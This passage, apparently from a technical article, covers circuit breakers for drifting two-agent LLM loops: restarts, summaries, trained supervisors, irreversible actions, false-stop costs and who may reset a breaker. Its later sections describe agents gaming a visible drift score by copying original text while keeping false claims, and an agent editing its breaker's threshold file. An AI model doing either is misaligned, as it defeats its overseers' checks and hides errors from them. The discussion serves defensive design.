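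Messages with figures worked no better than messages that only named the check, even though nearly half of those with figures contained the correct total. The agents apparently didn't need the answer as long as they knew where to look. A message such as "the last draft dropped a required fact" may therefore be enough for a two-agent loop.

These restarts followed exact checks, and there is much less evidence for restarts after a drift alarm. In a separate test with 25 runs, a retry fixed 4 of the 5 in which the agent had changed its goal. It didn't fix repeated actions or a series of tool errors, because the broken tool returned the same result again. In those cases, the main benefit was stopping early, as runs caught in a loop ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

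Şenol provides stronger evidence for replacing the history itself. In a second version of his long conversations, the model received only the current message and a correct summary of the budget or stock. Over all 100 turns, its accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher than with the full history. This gain is an upper limit on what re-anchoring can do, since a program calculated the summary and no model could introduce errors into it. The shorter prompt may also have helped. Still, software can keep many kinds of state this way, including prices, deadlines, approvals and lists of required facts.

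His shorter experiment fits the same pattern. Models received math problems in pieces, with or without their own earlier replies. Without those replies, GPT-4o-mini solved 43 of 48 problems, compared with 33 when they were included, and Mistral-7B solved 17, compared with 3. After the breaker trips, it may therefore be better to give the agents all the original information again and leave out most of their messages to each other.

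### Steering without stopping

A supervisor can also correct a loop while it runs. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a separate model that reads the goal and the work so far and decides whether to step in, for example when a verifier keeps rejecting good answers.

In tests on seven question-answering benchmarks, the supervisor monitored a group of five agents in different roles. It saw each handover between agents and could add a note or send the message back. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one. Without a supervisor, the group scored 42.5.

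| Supervisor | When it stepped in | Change in score | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | | 9.2 |
| Untrained | About a quarter of turns | −1.0 | 13.5 |
| Untrained | Every handover | −7.1 | 24.1 |
| Trained | About a quarter of turns | +3.9 | 10.4 |
| Trained | Every handover | +5.3 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor, Qwen3-8B with instructions to supervise, made the group perform worse, and more supervision did more harm. Training changed this by having the supervisor try several interventions at the same point and rewarding those that led to better answers than no intervention. When the trained supervisor stepped in at every handover, it still lowered the score on two of the seven benchmarks, both with questions that need only one search.

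A developer who adds a third agent to keep two others on track will usually be using an untrained supervisor. These results suggest testing the pair with and without it before relying on it, although a stronger model might not need special training. With a single search agent, the untrained supervisor did help, by 1.8 points, but the trained one helped by 6.7.

A simpler form of steering is to add a warning to the prompt. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tested six commercial models, with and without a drift alert, on 20 prompts that invited bad behaviour, such as destructive actions or invented history. The alert had a modest effect that varied by type of behaviour. Each test involved only one reply, so the results don't show whether a warning would still work after several cycles, or whether agents would start copying it as they copied the reminders in the echoing experiments.

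### E-mails, bookings and payments

Returning to an earlier version restores only the text. If an agent has e-mailed a customer, the customer still has the e-mail. The restored agent also has no record of sending it, so it may send it again.

Both problems are easier to prevent than to repair. The software should keep a log of completed actions outside the conversation, include it in the restored state, and block any action already in the log. It should handle each action according to how easily someone can reverse it.

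| Action | Before the action | After a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Save the old version | Restore it |
| Booking a refundable room | Record the booking number | Cancel the booking |
| E-mailing a customer | Hold the message until it passes an outside check | Send a correction |

A breaker alone isn't enough for the last kind of action. If the CUSUM in the example takes five cycles to trip and the agents send one message per cycle, customers receive about five messages from a drifting loop before it stops. The software can instead let the agents draft messages but send nothing until the loop has ended and the final text has passed its checks. For large payments or deletions, a person should approve the exact action, because even a loop that hasn't drifted can be wrong.

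### The price of a false stop

Whether a breaker is worth having depends on what each stop costs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs drift badly and each does $20 of damage if it continues. The breaker catches 40 of them but also stops 95 of the 950 healthy runs, so about 30% of its alarms are right. The table is based on the assumption that stopping a badly drifting run prevents all $20 of damage.

| | No breaker | Automatic restart at $1 | Human review at $10 |
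|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from missed drift | $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of 135 stops | $0 | $135 | $1,350 |
| Total | $1,000 | $335 | $1,550 |

Human review of every alarm costs more here than having no breaker, while automatic restarts cut the cost by two thirds. Restarts would still save money if they fixed only 45% of the drifting runs and nobody noticed the other 22, bringing the total to $775. If restarts were that unreliable and each missed drift cost $200 instead, human review would be the cheapest option, at $3,350 compared with $6,535 for restarts.

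A breaker based on anchor distance is most likely to stop a healthy run by mistake when the run makes a large and useful revision. If the developer only counts how many runs the breaker stops, the final drafts may become more conservative without anyone noticing the cause.

### Agents that satisfy the monitor

Agents can respond to a drift score that appears in their context. If the software tells the writer that its draft is too far from the original, the writer can copy a few sentences from the original and leave the false claims in place. The measured distance then falls, and the breaker doesn't stop the loop. The essays that pleased their judge more than they pleased human readers are a related case.

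The simplest defence is to keep the drift score out of both agents' prompts. This conflicts somewhat with the finding that restarted agents do best when they learn which check failed. A developer can get most of both benefits by telling the agents which check tripped the breaker and keeping another check hidden from them.

If developers adjust the prompts until the alarms stop, they select for loops that don't drift, but also unintentionally for loops whose drift the breaker can't detect. Occasional human review of runs that raised no alarm would show which kind they have.

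### Who may reset the breaker

Fowler recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker. The agents should at most be able to trip it. Otherwise, an agent that can run commands on its own server, as Ash and Flux could, might treat the threshold as an obstacle to its task and edit the file that contains it.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, turns this into a formal rule. The system may never change its own baseline while it runs. If drift falls below the threshold again within a set period, the system may resume by itself. If not, a named person has to choose between three decisions:

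- resume once, within a stated scope
- permanently bar the action in question
- recalibrate the baseline

The person signs the decision together with a record of the drift score, the cause of the halt and a digital fingerprint of the log. Changing the record later would invalidate the signature, and the system can't forge a new signature without the person's private key.

The drift score of a halted two-agent loop can't fall unless the software restores or rewrites the state, so automatic resumption amounts to a limited number of restarts. Requiring a signature to resume is probably excessive for a low-stakes loop, such as one that writes haiku. It makes more sense where a wrong decision to resume could cost a customer money and somebody might later deny having made it.

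Fernandez tested the procedure on 3,812 halts with a simulated model. The system recovered from 2,012 by itself and produced a signed decision for each of the other 1,800. A program made these decisions by comparing the drift score with fixed thresholds, and under the default settings it resumed all 1,800. The test shows that the record-keeping works, but a real person who approved 1,800 requests in a row would provide very little protection.

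Permission to recalibrate the baseline needs the most care, because the baseline sometimes has to change. In a separate test with six real models, the drift score passed the same threshold after 151 steps for Llama 3.2 3B and 264 for Gemma 4, while gpt-oss 20B stayed below it for all 500. A developer who switches models therefore has to measure the baseline again.

If each new baseline comes from the most recent runs, slow drift can raise it without tripping the breaker. Suppose a breaker trips when the average score is 0.05 above the baseline, and the score rises by 0.02 a month. With monthly recalibration, the score is never more than 0.02 above the latest baseline, yet after a year it has risen by 0.24. Whoever approves a new baseline should first compare it with the original as well as last month's, and read some of the outputs behind it.
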